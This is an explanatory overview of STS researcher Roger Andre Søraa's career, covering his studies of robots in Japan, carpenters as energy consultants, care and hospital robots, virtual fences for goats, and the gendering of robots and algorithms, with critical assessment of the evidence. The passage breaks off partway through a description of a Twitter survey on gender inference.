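# Roger Andre Søraa: career and research on robots, AI and society

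## Education and early research, to 2018

Roger Andre Søraa is Professor of Science and Technology Studies (STS) at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology (NTNU) in Trondheim. He studies the people who have to live and work with AI. His staff page, NTNU's *Roger A. Søraa*, lists current projects on AI in recruitment and in the homes of older people. He learned his methods by studying other subjects, first Japanese robots and then, for his doctorate, Norwegian carpenters.

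### The field, its terms and the department

STS mostly uses interviews, observation and documents to study how technology and society shape each other. Søraa's early work on what people call robots is a small example. He found that Westerners mostly say "it", while people in Japan commonly refer to an advanced robot by name, much as they would a person. (He was speaking to NTNU's research magazine in 2015, for the Norwegian SciTech News article *Hug a robot with your grandchild's voice*.) The same model of robot can therefore count as a different sort of thing in two countries, which examining the hardware would not reveal.

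In this field, a *script* is the use and the user that designers build into a technology. Telenoid, a Japanese robot that people hug during a voice call, has a nearly blank face. Søraa explained the idea as a shell "that could represent anyone". The designers counted on a grandparent who would hold the robot, hear a grandchild's voice and imagine the rest, and this imagined user is part of the script.

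*Domestication* is the process by which people fit a technology into their routines and give it meaning, often in ways its designers didn't intend. One carpenter in Søraa's doctoral research had a government energy calculator and the training to use it, but still wrote a customer's report without it.

A *boundary object* is a thing that several groups share and work with but understand differently. Søraa, Østby and Kvaal (2016) applied the term to robots in Japan in a conference talk in Kobe, *Japanese Robots as Boundary Objects between Continuity and Change*. An engineer, a museum visitor and an old person in care can all deal with the same robot but understand it differently.

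The idea of domestication was developed partly in Trondheim. British researchers had used it to study how goods and media enter people's homes. Merete Lie and Knut Holtan Sørensen, in their edited book *Making Technology Our Own?* (1996), connected it to research on why technologies take the form they do. Margrethe Aune wrote the book's chapter on the home computer and co-supervised Søraa's doctorate two decades later.

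Søraa took that doctorate at KULT, NTNU's Department of Interdisciplinary Studies of Culture, where he now works. KULT has about 60 researchers, most of them doctoral or postdoctoral fellows, who study technology and science, and gender and diversity, according to NTNU's *Department of Interdisciplinary Studies of Culture*. Its Centre for Technology and Society dates from 1988, according to NTNU's *Centre for Technology and Society*. Sørensen founded the centre with Håkon With Andersen and became its director in 1989. The department's list of doctoral defences, NTNU's *Disputaser*, includes theses on offshore wind, wolf management, dog ownership and Disney's young audience in Norway, so a thesis about carpenters was not unusual there.

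### Degrees

Søraa's first degree was a bachelor's in informatics, according to *Roger Andre Søraa* (2018) from Ruralis, a rural research institute where he later worked part-time. His master's degree and doctorate are in studies of technology and society. Per Østby and Stig Kvaal supervised his master's thesis, which he completed in 2014, and he then began a PhD at KULT.

Søraa defended his doctoral thesis on 15 June 2018. His main supervisor was Jøran Solli, and his co-supervisors were Håkon Fyhn and Aune (NTNU, 2018). The examiners were Kajsa Ellegård of Linköping University, Robert Bye of Nord University and Vivian Anette Lagesen of KULT. Norwegian candidates also give a trial lecture on a set topic. Søraa's was about how to keep a craft tradition alive in a building industry that is becoming more industrial and digital, and what the industry might gain or lose.

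### Robots in Japan

For his master's thesis, *Konnichiwa robot, sayonara human?* (2014) (roughly "Hello robot, goodbye human?"), Søraa spent a year in Tokyo and Osaka. He observed and interviewed in laboratories and science museums, on the view that nobody can understand a robot without knowing how the people who work on it think about it. He also described what it is like to control a "robot twin", and how "he", "she" and "it" get mixed up when people talk to such a machine or about it. (He took up gender directly in a 2017 article.)

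Norwegian SciTech News reprinted Søraa's account of visiting one laboratory, where he met a geminoid, a robot that looks almost exactly like a human being until it moves. To Søraa, "it felt like E.T. was visiting." He shook hands with the researchers in the room, but not with the robot professor, which was dressed in black and sat on a chair in the middle.

Søraa gives historical reasons why Japanese people seemed more at ease with such machines. Japan has had mechanical karakuri dolls since the 1730s. The magazine article tentatively adds Shinto, a religion that has done much to shape modern Japan, in which people worship *kami*, which can be gods, spirits or phenomena. Most Japanese also grow up with manga and anime, Søraa said, "in the same way we grew up with Donald Duck". In the thesis, he argues that these stories served as a script for robots before there were many real ones. Engineers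 and the public had read about robots all their lives, and the engineers built robots with those stories in mind, so people already had some idea of what a real robot was for by the time one reached a nursing home.

In the thesis, Søraa uses "boundary object" a little loosely when he writes of a Japanese "cultural acceptance of boundary-objects, such as robots". The term usually refers to something that different groups share but understand differently. Here he seems to mean something closer to a thing on the border between human and not human. Robots can fit both senses, but only the second explains why a culture might accept them.

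The last part of the thesis moves from the laboratory to elder care, where robots fetch medicine, help people walk, or provide cuddles. Japan's population was ageing fast, and the country was short of care workers. Søraa argued that older people's responses to the robots would indicate which roles a robot can fill. He told the magazine that Norwegians too would soon have robots as personal assistants and care providers, though perhaps not to the same degree. The article describes robots as a bonus that should supplement human contact and will never replace it. This is the journalist's wording, so it is best read as a paraphrase of what Søraa thought in 2015. He already saw some problems with the spread of robots, and he wanted people to consider culture whenever they introduce a new technology.

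Cross-cultural surveys give the cultural argument less support than one would expect. In *Cultural Variations in HAI*, a Vienna master's-level thesis, Kanya (2024) tested Japan's reputation as a robot-loving country. She showed 31 Austrian and 30 Japanese technical students videos of one small robot in four roles: hotel receptionist, waiter, tutor and companion for older people. The two groups had largely similar attitudes to robots in general, but the Japanese students were slightly more worried about dealing with robots on a personal level, and the robot in the videos made them more uncomfortable. However, they rated the receptionist and the waiter as more useful than the Austrians did. Both groups clearly preferred the companion to the tutor, which suggests that a robot's role matters a good deal wherever the respondent grew up. Kanya also cites several earlier studies that found Japanese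 respondents more cautious about robots than people in other countries.

An attitude survey of 61 students who watched videos can't settle whether history has made Japanese people readier to accept robots, and it doesn't directly test a claim about dolls and comic books. But if it had, surveys like this one should show some of that readiness, and mostly they don't.

Søraa also heard the argument during interviews and observations in laboratories and science museums, where one would expect to hear that robots come naturally to the Japanese. Šabanović (2014), who interviewed and observed Japanese roboticists, found that they invoke Japanese culture to win acceptance for their work, including Paro, the robot seal that Japanese nursing homes use. Søraa was partly alert to this, since he treats Japan's identity as a "robot nation" as something that many people construct together. Still, his year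 in Japan is better evidence of how people who work with robots explain their acceptance than of how much the Japanese public accepts them. In their 2016 talk, Søraa and colleagues presented the link between acceptance and older robot-like figures as a question, which seems about right.

### Carpenters as green-collar workers

In the doctoral thesis *Crafting practices in the framing of sustainable buildings*, which hardly mentions robots, Søraa (2018) studied craftspeople who renovate and build homes under Norway's climate policies. Buildings use about 40 percent of the country's energy, and earlier researchers had described craftspeople as a barrier to reducing that use. The thesis grew out of a larger KULT project, Crafting Climate Transitions from Below, for which the researchers did more than 50 interviews and spent weeks on building sites.

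It consists of an introduction and four articles. In the first, Fyhn, Søraa and Solli ask why it is so hard to get private homes renovated to save energy. They relate the difficulty to government by numbers. The state has a fixed, measurable idea of a sustainable building, but houses and the building trade don't fit it neatly, and craftspeople who work as energy consultants stand between the two.

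The fourth article, Fyhn and Søraa's *Craftsmanship in the Machine* (2017), is the only one that involves robots, which make wooden building elements in a factory. It follows a team of carpenters building five nine-storey student blocks in Trondheim on a tightly scheduled, factory-like site. Fyhn did the fieldwork in several periods between February and November 2016. According to one forecast at the time, 72 percent of Norwegian carpenters would be redundant within twenty years. The builders weren't much worried about this, because building is so unpredictable, but they did worry about losing their craft and becoming assembly workers. Fyhn and Søraa concluded that the site needed as much skill as a traditional one. They call this skill "workmanship of uncertainty", the ability to reliably produce a result despite unpredictable problems. The construction company, Veidekke, had kept its carpenters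 on permanent contracts and involved them in planning while competitors were turning to agency labour. This made it a favourable case, and Fyhn and Søraa say that the craft will only last where companies offer such conditions.

Søraa wrote the second article, *Crafting environmental policies into action* (2018), alone. It draws on interviews with seventeen carpenters who had become certified energy consultants. He and a colleague met five in person in spring 2015, and he telephoned the other twelve in autumn 2016. He calls them "green-collar workers", people who put energy policy into practice with their hands. The term goes back to the 1970s, and one influential definition describes green-collar jobs as a way into work for people who face barriers to it. The carpenters don't fit that definition because they were skilled and fairly well paid, and the new role added to a trade they already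 had.

Søraa sorts the carpenters' work as energy consultants into economizing, controlling, coordinating and selling. Selling caused the most discomfort. A consultation paid little, but the renovation that might follow could bring in a hundred times as much, so carpenters who recommended renovating often hoped to get the job. One said that "the renovation part is the reason I am an energy consultant". Another doubted that seller and adviser were a good combination. Carpenters depend on their reputation, and several saw that homeowners might mistake honest advice for a sales pitch.

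### The calculator

For the third article, *Energy consultants calculating sustainability for residential buildings*, Søraa, Fyhn and Solli (2019) interviewed 22 users and producers of an energy calculator and took part in the training for consultants. This article is the closest to Søraa's later work because it covers both the people who made a tool and the people who had to use it, as does his later research on robots in homes and hospitals.

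Enova, the state enterprise that promotes energy efficiency, developed the calculator for consultants to use on home visits. It represents a house as a set of standard measurements. Its script assumes a user who takes those measurements in the prescribed way, enters them all, and produces a plan that the homeowner can carry out to Enova's standard and get funding for. Enova taught this use on weekend courses that ended with a test, and listed those who passed in a public register. A consultation cost about 10,000 kroner, of which Enova would pay up to half.

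Carpenters told Søraa that using the calculator was quite straightforward for an ordinary house. Old houses have nooks and crannies that the standard inputs can't account for, so the work was slower and took what some carpenters called creativity. Carpenters also know things about a house that don't go into a form. One said that the information about a house doesn't always match the reality, and that nobody can be sure what is behind a wall before opening it up.

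Enova supported only extensive, expensive renovations, which most homeowners didn't want to pay for. One consultant mentioned a payback time of 60 years. Many consultants found it hard to recommend something they didn't believe in, and thought it made more sense to improve a house gradually, as parts of it came due for maintenance.

The carpenters domesticated the tool selectively. The consultant who wrote his own report did so for a customer who had found him through Enova's register and then realised he wouldn't qualify for support. The carpenter assessed the house, estimated the costs and charged no more than 5,000 kroner, about what he thought the customer would have paid for the official version. This saved him hours of data entry, but the house never entered Enova's system in the proper form, and the owner could not go on to renovate with Enova's money. Søraa comments that this was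 logical as craft practice but not as system control. The carpenter had kept the part of the role that suited his trade, looking over a house and giving advice, and dropped the part the state most wanted.

Søraa, Fyhn and Solli found a "striking lack of connection" between the calculator's script and its domestication, which they attributed to energy consultants having too little part in designing and introducing it. They recommended involving consultants earlier and keeping them involved throughout.

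That is plausible, and consultants could surely have warned the designers about old houses. But interviews are better at finding where a tool causes problems than at proving why, and there was no calculator designed with carpenters to compare this one with. Money was also a factor. The carpenter who skipped the calculator said he would do a job his own way instead of Enova's if it paid him more. A better form would not have changed that or lowered the threshold for support, which was a policy decision.

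## Robots in homes, hospitals and farms, 2016 to 2025

After his doctorate, Søraa stayed at KULT as a researcher and returned to studying robots, this time in Norway. From 2018 to 2020 he led the robot research project My Robot Friend, according to Kjonnsforskning.no's *Intelligent robots may strengthen gender norms*. Until December 2021 he also worked part-time at Ruralis on SmaT, a project on smart technology for sustainable farming. He has also been editor in chief of the *Nordic Journal of Science and Technology Studies*.

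Public services in the Nordic countries use the term *welfare technology* for the sensors, alarms and robots they bring into care. Søraa's projects in this area include RoboCare, eWare, LIFEBOTS, Robotics4EU and Caring Futures, for which he is the contact person. He has worked mainly with Artur Serrano, of NTNU's Department of Neuromedicine and Movement Science, where Søraa also had a post, and Gunhild Tøndel, of the Department of Sociology and Political Science. eWare tested a robot and home sensors with older people in four countries, and Søraa based his most detailed robot study on its Norwegian trial. LIFEBOTS, an EU project, helped fund the resulting article. Robotics4EU was about responsible robotics in Europe, and according to NTNU, KULT led its work on healthcare and societal readiness. The NTNU staff page of a colleague, Nienke Bruijning, lists two Robotics4EU workshops that Søraa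 helped run in 2021 and 2022, on the future of robots in healthcare and on working and living with robots.

### Children at a research fair

Søraa and colleagues took robots to Trondheim's annual research fair in 2017 and 2019 and asked children aged 6 to 13 what they thought of them. The three robots, Pepper, AV1 and Tessa, were social robots, which interact with people through speech, gesture or touch. Pepper is a white plastic humanoid, 121 cm tall, that moves and talks by itself. AV1 takes a sick pupil's place in the classroom. The pupil controls it from home with an app, looks around the room through its camera, and can light up its head instead of raising a hand. Tessa is a wooden flowerpot with felt flowers and blinking amber eyes that gives spoken reminders to people with dementia.

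In 2017, 77 children filled in a survey about Pepper and AV1, and in 2019 another 30 filled in one about Tessa. The researchers also talked to some of the children. Few found the robots scary (8 percent for Pepper, 4 percent for AV1 and none for Tessa). Søraa told Norwegian SciTech News (2020) that he was interested in what young people think about robots looking after their own older relatives, because much of the discussion about social robots concerns elder care. Seventy-six percent of the children agreed that Pepper could help the elderly in their daily lives, but only 60 percent agreed that it could take care of their grandparents. For Tessa, the figures were 97 and 86 percent.

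The team attributed the gap to personal ties, which may be right. But one statement was about helping and the other about taking care of someone, which demands much more of a robot. With Tessa, the gap was only about three children. The researchers also suggested that a young child's grandparents may be under 50 and not need a robot. One 11-year-old thought Tessa could help a forgetful great-grandfather who lived alone.

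The team also concluded that simple robots with "just enough" functions suited their purposes better than an all-rounder like Pepper. At the fair, however, the light in the tent was too poor for Pepper to recognise faces, and the noise confused its speech recognition. Some of its guesses at people's ages were wrong by decades, which some people did not take well. Tessa appeared two years later, with more staff at the stand and more time for each child. These differences make the survey a poor comparison of designs. It is more convincing as a test of Pepper, because few places where people would use a robot have ideal light and sound.

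### A flowerpot in the living room

Tessa is meant for the living room of someone with dementia. In *The social dimension of domesticating technology* (2021), Søraa, Pernille Nyvoll, Tøndel, Serrano and Eduard Fosch-Villaronga, who works on law and technology at Leiden, followed eight people who had it there. They were aged 66 to 89, lived alone in the same Norwegian municipality, and had a mild or moderate cognitive impairment. Two dropped out. The researchers also interviewed ten informal caregivers, mostly relatives, and three municipal health workers. They saw people between one and six times, usually for over an hour, and later held a focus group with four of the caregivers.

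The eWare system combined Tessa with a set of sensors called SensaraCare. It had motion sensors in the bathroom, bedroom and living room, and contact sensors on the refrigerator and front door. A relative used a website to set a goal, such as eating breakfast within a certain hour. If the refrigerator stayed shut, Tessa gave up to two spoken reminders. If it opened, Tessa gave a message of approval. The relative could follow this in an app. The sensors also learned the household's usual pattern, so the system could alert the family to a change, such as a run of skipped meals.

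Domestication researchers in the Trondheim tradition distinguish three dimensions. The practical dimension is what people physically do with a technology, the symbolic is what it means to them, and the cognitive is what they learn through it and how their routines change.

Tessa usually stood near the television, where its owner could see and hear it, but its speech was often hard to make out. Several people needed a hearing aid to understand the messages, and one of them disliked wearing one. Relatives called the voice unclear, and some wished it spoke the local dialect.

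Tessa's symbolic meaning varied more. One participant threatened to throw Tessa out of the window and left the project. "Alex" (all the names are invented) had lived with reduced cognitive abilities for life and followed the same plan every week, so the reminders were of no use. Yet at the researcher's second visit, Alex was afraid that someone would take Tessa away. People called it "the doll", "the old lady" or "my friend", and nobody thought it looked like a robot.

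Cognitive domestication is hard to apply to people who are losing their memory. One person kept unplugging the system, as Norwegians learn to do with appliances they aren't using. "Charlie" talked so much about a cat that the researchers considered adding pet care to the reminders, until a relative told them that the cat had died years earlier. Others understood Tessa but ignored it, including "Paris", who answered the breakfast reminder with "I'll eat when I'm hungry". "Kim" had the best result, eating breakfast on time almost every day after the first or second reminder, and Kim's general health improved. But Kim never went on the Sunday walk that the researchers had suggested as another goal, giving the weather as the reason.

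The three dimensions didn't explain why the same equipment did so much in one home and so little in another. Søraa and colleagues therefore proposed a fourth, the *social dimension*, which covers how people relate to one another while they take up a technology and how the technology then changes those relations. Besides the user and the technology, which the older model already covered, the researcher also has to look at the daughter who writes the reminders, the siblings who hear from her, the nurse who wonders whether the flowerpot is filming, and the municipality that pays.

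"Sasha", a relative who lived near Paris, had been afraid to leave Paris alone for several hours. With the app, Sasha could see that Paris was up and about, and started going out in the evening again. Sasha still visited, but more for company than to check on Paris. Paris's habits hardly changed, and the system mainly affected Sasha. The same was true in several homes. The older people mostly dealt with Tessa, while their relatives mostly dealt with the sensors, which mattered more to the relatives than Tessa did.

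"Luka" had no close family. A care worker, "Jan", took the relative's place in the system, but had little working time to spend on it, and most of Jan's colleagues knew little about it. Luka heard the same reminders for a long time and did not become any keener on the tasks, but was much easier to persuade when a care worker offered to come along to the shop. Considering the social dimension suggests that Luka's reluctance was related to the missing relative, whose unpaid time the designers had taken for granted in the script. Looking only at Luka and Tessa would suggest poor motivation instead.

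Relatives' trust in the sensors also depended on what they already believed. One caregiver's parent said that the doorbell rang late at night and that they had been out to see who it was. The sensors registered no open door, which reassured the caregiver and delayed a move to a nursing home. In another case, the sensors registered someone going out at about two in the morning. The family assumed a fault and joked about a romantic admirer, although the technicians found nothing wrong. Søraa and colleagues discuss this as a matter of trust, but it is also a safety problem, because the family dismissed a warning that a person with dementia may really have been outside at night.

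How new the fourth dimension is depends on which older theory it is compared with. British researchers had described domestication as a series of stages, the last of which, conversion, covers how people show a technology to others and talk about it. Zafrani, Nimrod and Edan (2026) still use that stage in *A robot in the living room*, their study of very old people with a robotic personal trainer. They found that some involved family and friends while others kept the robot to themselves. But conversion starts from an owner, and Sasha, who used the system every day from another house, does not fit very well as either owner or audience. The new term seems useful for such cases, though "social" is a broad name for it.

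### Transport robots with a local accent

Robots at St. Olavs Hospital in Trondheim already used the dialect that relatives wanted for Tessa. In 2006 the hospital introduced 21 automated guided vehicles (AGVs), the first in Scandinavia. These wheeled steel boxes carry food, equipment and rubbish along fixed routes, navigate by laser, and ride the lifts by themselves. They play a few recorded sentences to get people to move, for which the hospital chose a voice with a strong local accent.

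Søraa and Marianne Fostervold wrote about hospital robots in *The secret lives of Automated Guided Vehicles (AGVs) at a Norwegian hospital* (2021). The study began as research on architecture, according to Norwegian SciTech News' *An automated box on wheels* (2021). Fostervold and her colleagues followed staff, patients and visitors through the Women and Children's Centre and asked them where they were going, why they took that route and how they felt. People kept bringing up the robots. One father, who had learned that his child had terminal cancer, was walking the corridors when he saw an AGV stuck between some trolleys. It was moving back and forth and telling the trolleys, in broad dialect, that it was a hospital robot and they had to move. It made him smile, and he remembered it as a bright moment in a dark time.

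A nurse, however, described an AGV taking over a lift while she was using it to move a patient from recovery. The AGVs could override other users, so she had to get out in the basement with the patient and wait for the robot to finish. Søraa concluded that designers should not let a transport robot take a lift from a sick patient.

Søraa and Fostervold found that people gave social qualities to machines that nobody had designed to be social, and that the voice contributed a lot to this. The researchers hadn't asked about robots, so they can't have prompted these stories, which is a strength of the study. But people who barely noticed the AGVs had no reason to mention them, so the interviews probably make the robots seem more memorable than they were. Søraa also argues that the humour helps people accept robots, and through them other new technologies. The study can't establish that, because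 no ward had AGVs with a bland voice for comparison. Humour also probably wouldn't have resolved the nurse's complaint, which was about priority in the lift.

Søraa and Fostervold suggest social domestication as a fourth dimension here too. The idea fits this setting only loosely, because a visitor to a children's ward doesn't acquire a robot or decide where it goes, and may meet it only once.

### Whether care robots help

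These studies looked at how people responded to robots that already existed. In *What do Older Adults Want from Social Robots?*, Søraa, Tøndel, Kharas and Serrano (2022) wanted to start with older people's wishes, because developers often design for needs they only assume older people have. They analysed six group interviews about care robots with users of health services, relatives and professional caregivers. They argue that developers should find out what older adults want and fear before putting robots into care, and should include the people around them, who will often have to use the robot too. According to a later article by other researchers, *User Needs and Preferences for Multimodal Interaction in Social Robots*, the older people hoped for a robot that would understand them, remember their preferences and keep them company like a friend, but they worried about excessive control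 and loss of privacy. Privacy is hard to reconcile with remembering preferences, since the robot has to keep a record of them.

Asking people in advance also has limits. In the home study, an interview before the trial would have recorded a refusal from "Robin", who had imagined a robot as a frightening mechanical thing that walks and was wary of having one. Robin became comfortable with Tessa after a while.

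None of this research can show whether care robots help older people on average. The home trial had eight users and no comparison group, and the system was a prototype that at one stage notified caregivers that it would give evening reminders in the middle of the night. Relatives often spoke for the users. Some families had volunteered after reading about the project in a newspaper and were probably keener than most. Kim's health improved, but the researchers say breakfast may not have been the only cause.

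Studies like these are much better at showing how a device helps or fails. A trial that only counted completed goals would have recorded that several users didn't reach theirs, but not that some couldn't hear the reminders, or that a reminder to make dinner is pointless for someone who gets meals delivered. It would probably also have missed Sasha's evenings, because Sasha was not the patient.

In the home study, Søraa and colleagues regard the system as a supplement to other care and think it should be introduced early, while people can still form habits around it. Several caregivers said it would have been more useful two years earlier. The researchers also ask whether the benefit comes from the technology or from the way it reorganised relations between people. If it was the latter, they write, other ways of organising care might have the same effect. This is the most important question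 in the article, and more interviews are unlikely to settle it. That would require comparing homes that have the robot and sensors with homes that have only the sensors, and with homes where a person calls or visits more often. Luka's trips to the shop suggest that company might do well in such a comparison, as does the experience of the caregiver who still phoned every evening about a parent's medicine because "it doesn't help if Tessa says it, I have to call as well."

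### Goats and readiness levels

At Ruralis, Søraa studied virtual fences for goats. Each goat wears a collar that plays tones as it nears a boundary and gives it a shock if it continues. In the seminar talk *Geita og bondens nye hverdag med virtuelle gjerder* (roughly "The goat and the farmer's new everyday life with virtual fences"), Søraa (2021) reported that most goats learned the system quickly, and that some grazed beyond the boundary while the tones played, then ran back before the shock.

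The collars changed farmers' work too. According to Norwegian SciTech News (2021), Søraa and Jostein Vik, a professor at NTNU and Ruralis, found that the collars made it easier to keep goats as a sideline. Farmers could also rent out goats to clear vegetation under power lines or along roads, where physical fences take a lot of work. They could find an animal sooner if it was stuck or a predator was near, which Søraa considered a form of care.

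A collar that works may still fail if the law forbids it or nobody buys it. Engineers usually rate a new technology by its *technology readiness level*, which runs from 1, for a basic principle, to 9, for a system proven in real use. In *Balanced readiness level assessment (BRLa)* (2021), Vik, Melås, Egil Petter Stræte and Søraa added four more scales, for the market, regulation, acceptance and organisation. The resulting profile shows where a technology lags. A virtual fence, for instance, could score high on technology and low on regulation if animal welfare rules did not allow the shocks, and its makers would then know that improving the technology was not their most urgent need. The team tried the method on 36 new farm technologies.

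Ruralis turned it into a free online calculator for developers, equipment dealers, incubators and consultants. According to *Now you can test whether new technology is ready to be used* (Bruset, 2022), it also works for technologies outside farming. A follow-up paper that Søraa also co-wrote, *Critical support for different stages of innovation in agriculture* (Stræte, Vik et al., 2022), examined what support a farm technology needs at each stage of its development.

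The acceptance scale is the closest to Søraa's other research. It leads to his present interest in *societal readiness levels*, which rate how well a technology fits the society that will use it. These levels were part of KULT's work in Robotics4EU. A score makes concerns about this fit easier to present to an engineer or a funder, but it also reduces them to a number, much as Enova's calculator did with old houses. Tessa would be hard to score because it suited Alex but did little for Luka, and an average would not describe either person's experience.

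A readiness score is also a poor guide to what people come to feel for a machine. Søraa and Kharas discussed such feelings in a 2025 chapter on robots and human emotions. The subject had already come up in the home study. Kim asked the researchers how to reply correctly to Tessa, and later said more than once that it would be better if Tessa could answer back. Charlie, who knew that a grown-up child had written the reminders, thought of the family when hearing them. Søraa and colleagues cite a warning from Sherry Turkle, who studies people's relationships with technology, that companion robots may make lonely people lonelier. They add that a municipality would find this hard to check, since it can count a person's social contacts but can't measure how lonely that person feels.

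## Gender and diversity in robots and algorithms, 2017 to 2026

Some people who had the flowerpot robot Tessa at home gendered it by calling it "the old lady". *Gendering* means treating a person or thing as male, female or another gender because of its looks, voice, name or role. Søraa had already written about this habit in *Mechanical genders* (2017). He uses "mechanical genders" for the genders that people give to robots.

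### How robots get a gender

In the article, Søraa compares different robots and relates them to established definitions of human gender. Animal-like robots often have what he calls an "anything is fine" gender, because the user decides. Sex robots are at the other extreme. Between them are Pepper, the white humanoid from the research fair, and Matsukoroid, an android copy of the Japanese comedian Matsuko. Søraa came across the pair while living in Japan. He described Matsuko to Kjonnsforskning.no as a man who presents himself as a woman and calls himself a drag queen. The copy looks the same and got its own talk show. Søraa left open whether it is male, female or queer. From such cases he concludes that "the more humanlike a robot becomes, the more gendered it becomes".

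Language matters too, since English speakers often need a "he" or "she" to discuss a robot and Japanese speakers mostly don't. Pepper's Japanese maker, SoftBank, insists that the robot is gender neutral, but Schiebinger (2019) noticed that the company's website called it "he". According to Søraa, many Westerners take Pepper for female, perhaps because of its high voice, while his colleagues at NTNU would say "I saw him over there" and rarely called it "it". This is in some tension with his 2015 claim that Westerners mostly use "it" for robots, although Pepper may be an exception because it is so humanlike. Even then, its humanlike body would explain why people give it a gender but not which one they choose.

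Experiments support the claim less than one might expect. In *Gender and Robots*, Widder (2022) reviewed 46 empirical studies from 2018 or earlier and found that people take robots to be male by default, even robots with no humanlike features. In one study, only 1 percent of the people who named such a robot gave it a female name. In another, hospital staff used male pronouns for a robot that looked nothing like a person. Roomba owners, however, gave their vacuum cleaners female names as often as male ones.

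In an experiment with 144 undergraduates, cues changed the gender participants saw in a robot. They saw it as female in pink earmuffs, male without them, and even more male in a man's hat. Widder objects that this is evidence about only that one robot. Another study in the review suggests that people see a robot as more human when it matches a gender stereotype. If so, Søraa's claim may also hold in reverse, with gender making a robot seem humanlike.

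In *Robot's Gendering Trouble*, Perugia and Lisy (2023) started from 553 papers to review how researchers have varied robots' gender and with what effects. The review covers only humanoid robots, so it can't compare them with more mechanical ones. A proper test would show people versions of one robot that differ in human likeness and record how they talk about each. Until someone does this, the safest claim is that a robot's humanlike design gives people more cues for assigning it a gender.

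García Velázquez (2023) makes a more basic objection, arguing that gender arises when a person and a robot meet and keeps changing, rather than being something a robot has more or less of. Her best example is Mitra, an assistant robot that the company Invento Robotics designed to be neutral. People took it for male, then found a male robot wrong for an assistant's job, so the company built a "younger sister", Mitri. The Japanese see Wakamaru, a yellow household robot named after a samurai, as male, but Westerners tend to see a petticoat and think it is female. Owners of Sony's robot dog Aibo had to choose "boy", "girl" or "undecided" during set-up and could not change the answer later. This resembles Søraa's "anything is fine" gender, except that the script still requires the owner to answer.

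Søraa would probably accept most of this. His subtitle is about how *humans* gender robots, and his colleague Merete Lie said in 2003 that "things do not have gender as such, but our gaze is gendered". His sentence about humanlike robots is better read as a prediction about people than as a description of machines.

In the interview, Søraa also said that robots both reflect and shape gender roles. He argued that someone who grows up with women in the kitchen will build that into a robot, and that people who get used to female voices providing a service may come to expect service from women. He suggested imagining whether a robot from the 1950s would have held doors open, and whom it would have hugged.

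There is decent evidence that robots reflect gender roles. In one study that Widder covers, 163 people preferred a healthcare robot that seemed female and a security robot that seemed male. It is harder to show that robots also shape gender roles, because these studies measure how people react to robots, not how they treat other people afterwards. Søraa's argument that they do is plausible but mostly untested. Widder still advises designers not to exploit stereotypes, even where a stereotype makes a robot easier to deal with.

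Søraa has returned to the subject twice with Nienke Bruijning. In a 2023 chapter on Sophia, a talking humanoid to which Saudi Arabia granted citizenship, they treat the robot as a boundary object. The subtitle lists four ways of seeing it: "cyborg-woman, fashionista, citizen, and imagination". In a 2026 article with Sofia Moratti and Ingvil Hellstrand, listed in NTNU's *Sofia Moratti*, they discuss gender in science fiction and in real AI, and argue that second-wave feminism, the women's movement of the 1960s to 1980s, is still relevant. The interest in fiction goes back to Søraa's thesis, where manga served as a script for robots.

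In 2020 Søraa worked on Gendered Innovations 2, a European Commission project about including sex and gender in research. Gendered Innovations' *Analyzing Gender and Intersectionality in Social Robots* cites his *Mechanical genders* when noting that researchers have tested names, colours, faces and voices as gender cues but know much less about movement and gesture. It also advises designers to consider users' height and weight, and cites his work on exoskeletons.

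### Users whom designers leave out

Søraa wrote much of this work with Adam Poulsen and Eduard Fosch-Villaronga, the Leiden researcher who also took part in the Tessa study. Poulsen was then a doctoral student in Australia, researching how to design robots for older LGBTIQA+ people, according to Charles Sturt University's *Charles Sturt PhD student co-authors article on potential LGBTIQA+ biases in robotics*.

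The three published "Queering machines", a short comment in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, in 2020. Queering a technology means questioning its designers' assumptions about gender and sexuality. For example, a companion robot might be scripted to ask an old man about his wife, even though he may have had a husband. Leiden University (2020) reported that the researchers found only a few earlier works on LGBTQ+ matters in the design of robots and AI. The comment is more useful as an argument for such research than as evidence of how often robots fail queer users, which hardly anyone had studied.

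Exoskeletons, robotic frames that people wear to support their movements, also exclude some users. In *Exoskeletons for all*, Søraa and Fosch-Villaronga (2020) examined three of the largest manufacturers and their criteria for users, which include height, weight and health. They found that designers tend to make one size for everyone. They write that this makes sense for a company that wants a return on its investment but is less fair to the people who need the device. Søraa told Norwegian SciTech News that he wanted designers "to think more inclusively".

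The article relies on *intersectionality*, the idea that disadvantages such as those of gender, age, class and race combine and cannot be understood one at a time. A minimum height, for instance, rules out more women than men. If a manufacturer also excludes people with a condition that is common in old age, a short old woman could be excluded on either ground, and a company that checked its figures only for women or only for old people might not notice how few old women qualify. Some limits surely exist for safety, since a frame that doesn't fit could injure its wearer, but that is a reason to make more sizes rather than ignore the people outside the range.

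Fosch-Villaronga later pursued the subject with other colleagues. For *My Body, My Exoskeleton* (Seaborn, Fosch-Villaronga et al., 2025), they asked laypeople to draw exoskeletons and explain their drawings. The responses showed some concern about different bodies and needs but also a lack of concern, which suggests that involving users doesn't guarantee an inclusive design.

### How a platform guesses gender

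*Gender inference* is an algorithm's guess at a user's gender from data such as posts or behaviour, and a wrong guess is called *misgendering*. Social media companies use these guesses to target advertising and personalise what people see.

Developers train a gender classifier on material that somebody has labelled as coming from men or from women. The program extracts features, such as words, profile pictures, likes or contacts, and learns which are more common under each label. It then gives a new user the label that better fits the same features in their account. *A little bird told me your gender* (Fosch-Villaronga, Poulsen and colleagues, 2021) describes a classifier for an online message board about AIDS. In its training data, women used "thank", "bless", "scary" and "illness" about twice as often as men, who preferred "accurate", "important", "issue" and "aches". The classifier would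 therefore have been more likely to mislabel a man who used words such as "scary" and "thank".

More data makes gender predictions more accurate. In earlier research on Facebook, predictions were correct about 60 percent of the time with one like, about 70 percent with five, and 93 percent with 250.

One user in the team's later survey had posted mainly about research and politics on X (formerly Twitter) and found that the platform had classified them as "male". The user wondered whether the platform was implying that "these are male activities and not female". This could well be right, because if men wrote most of the political posts in the training data, the program would treat posting about politics as evidence of being a man. The user would then see content and adverts aimed at men. Neither the user nor the researchers could check, because X's code isn't public and the company tells users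 only that it relies on their profile and activity.

### Two surveys of Twitter users

For the 2021 article, Søraa, Fosch-Villaronga, Poulsen and Bart Custers circulated a survey on Twitter for four days in May 2020. They told people where to find the gender listed in their account settings and asked whether it was right. Of 109 respondents, 21 said it was wrong.

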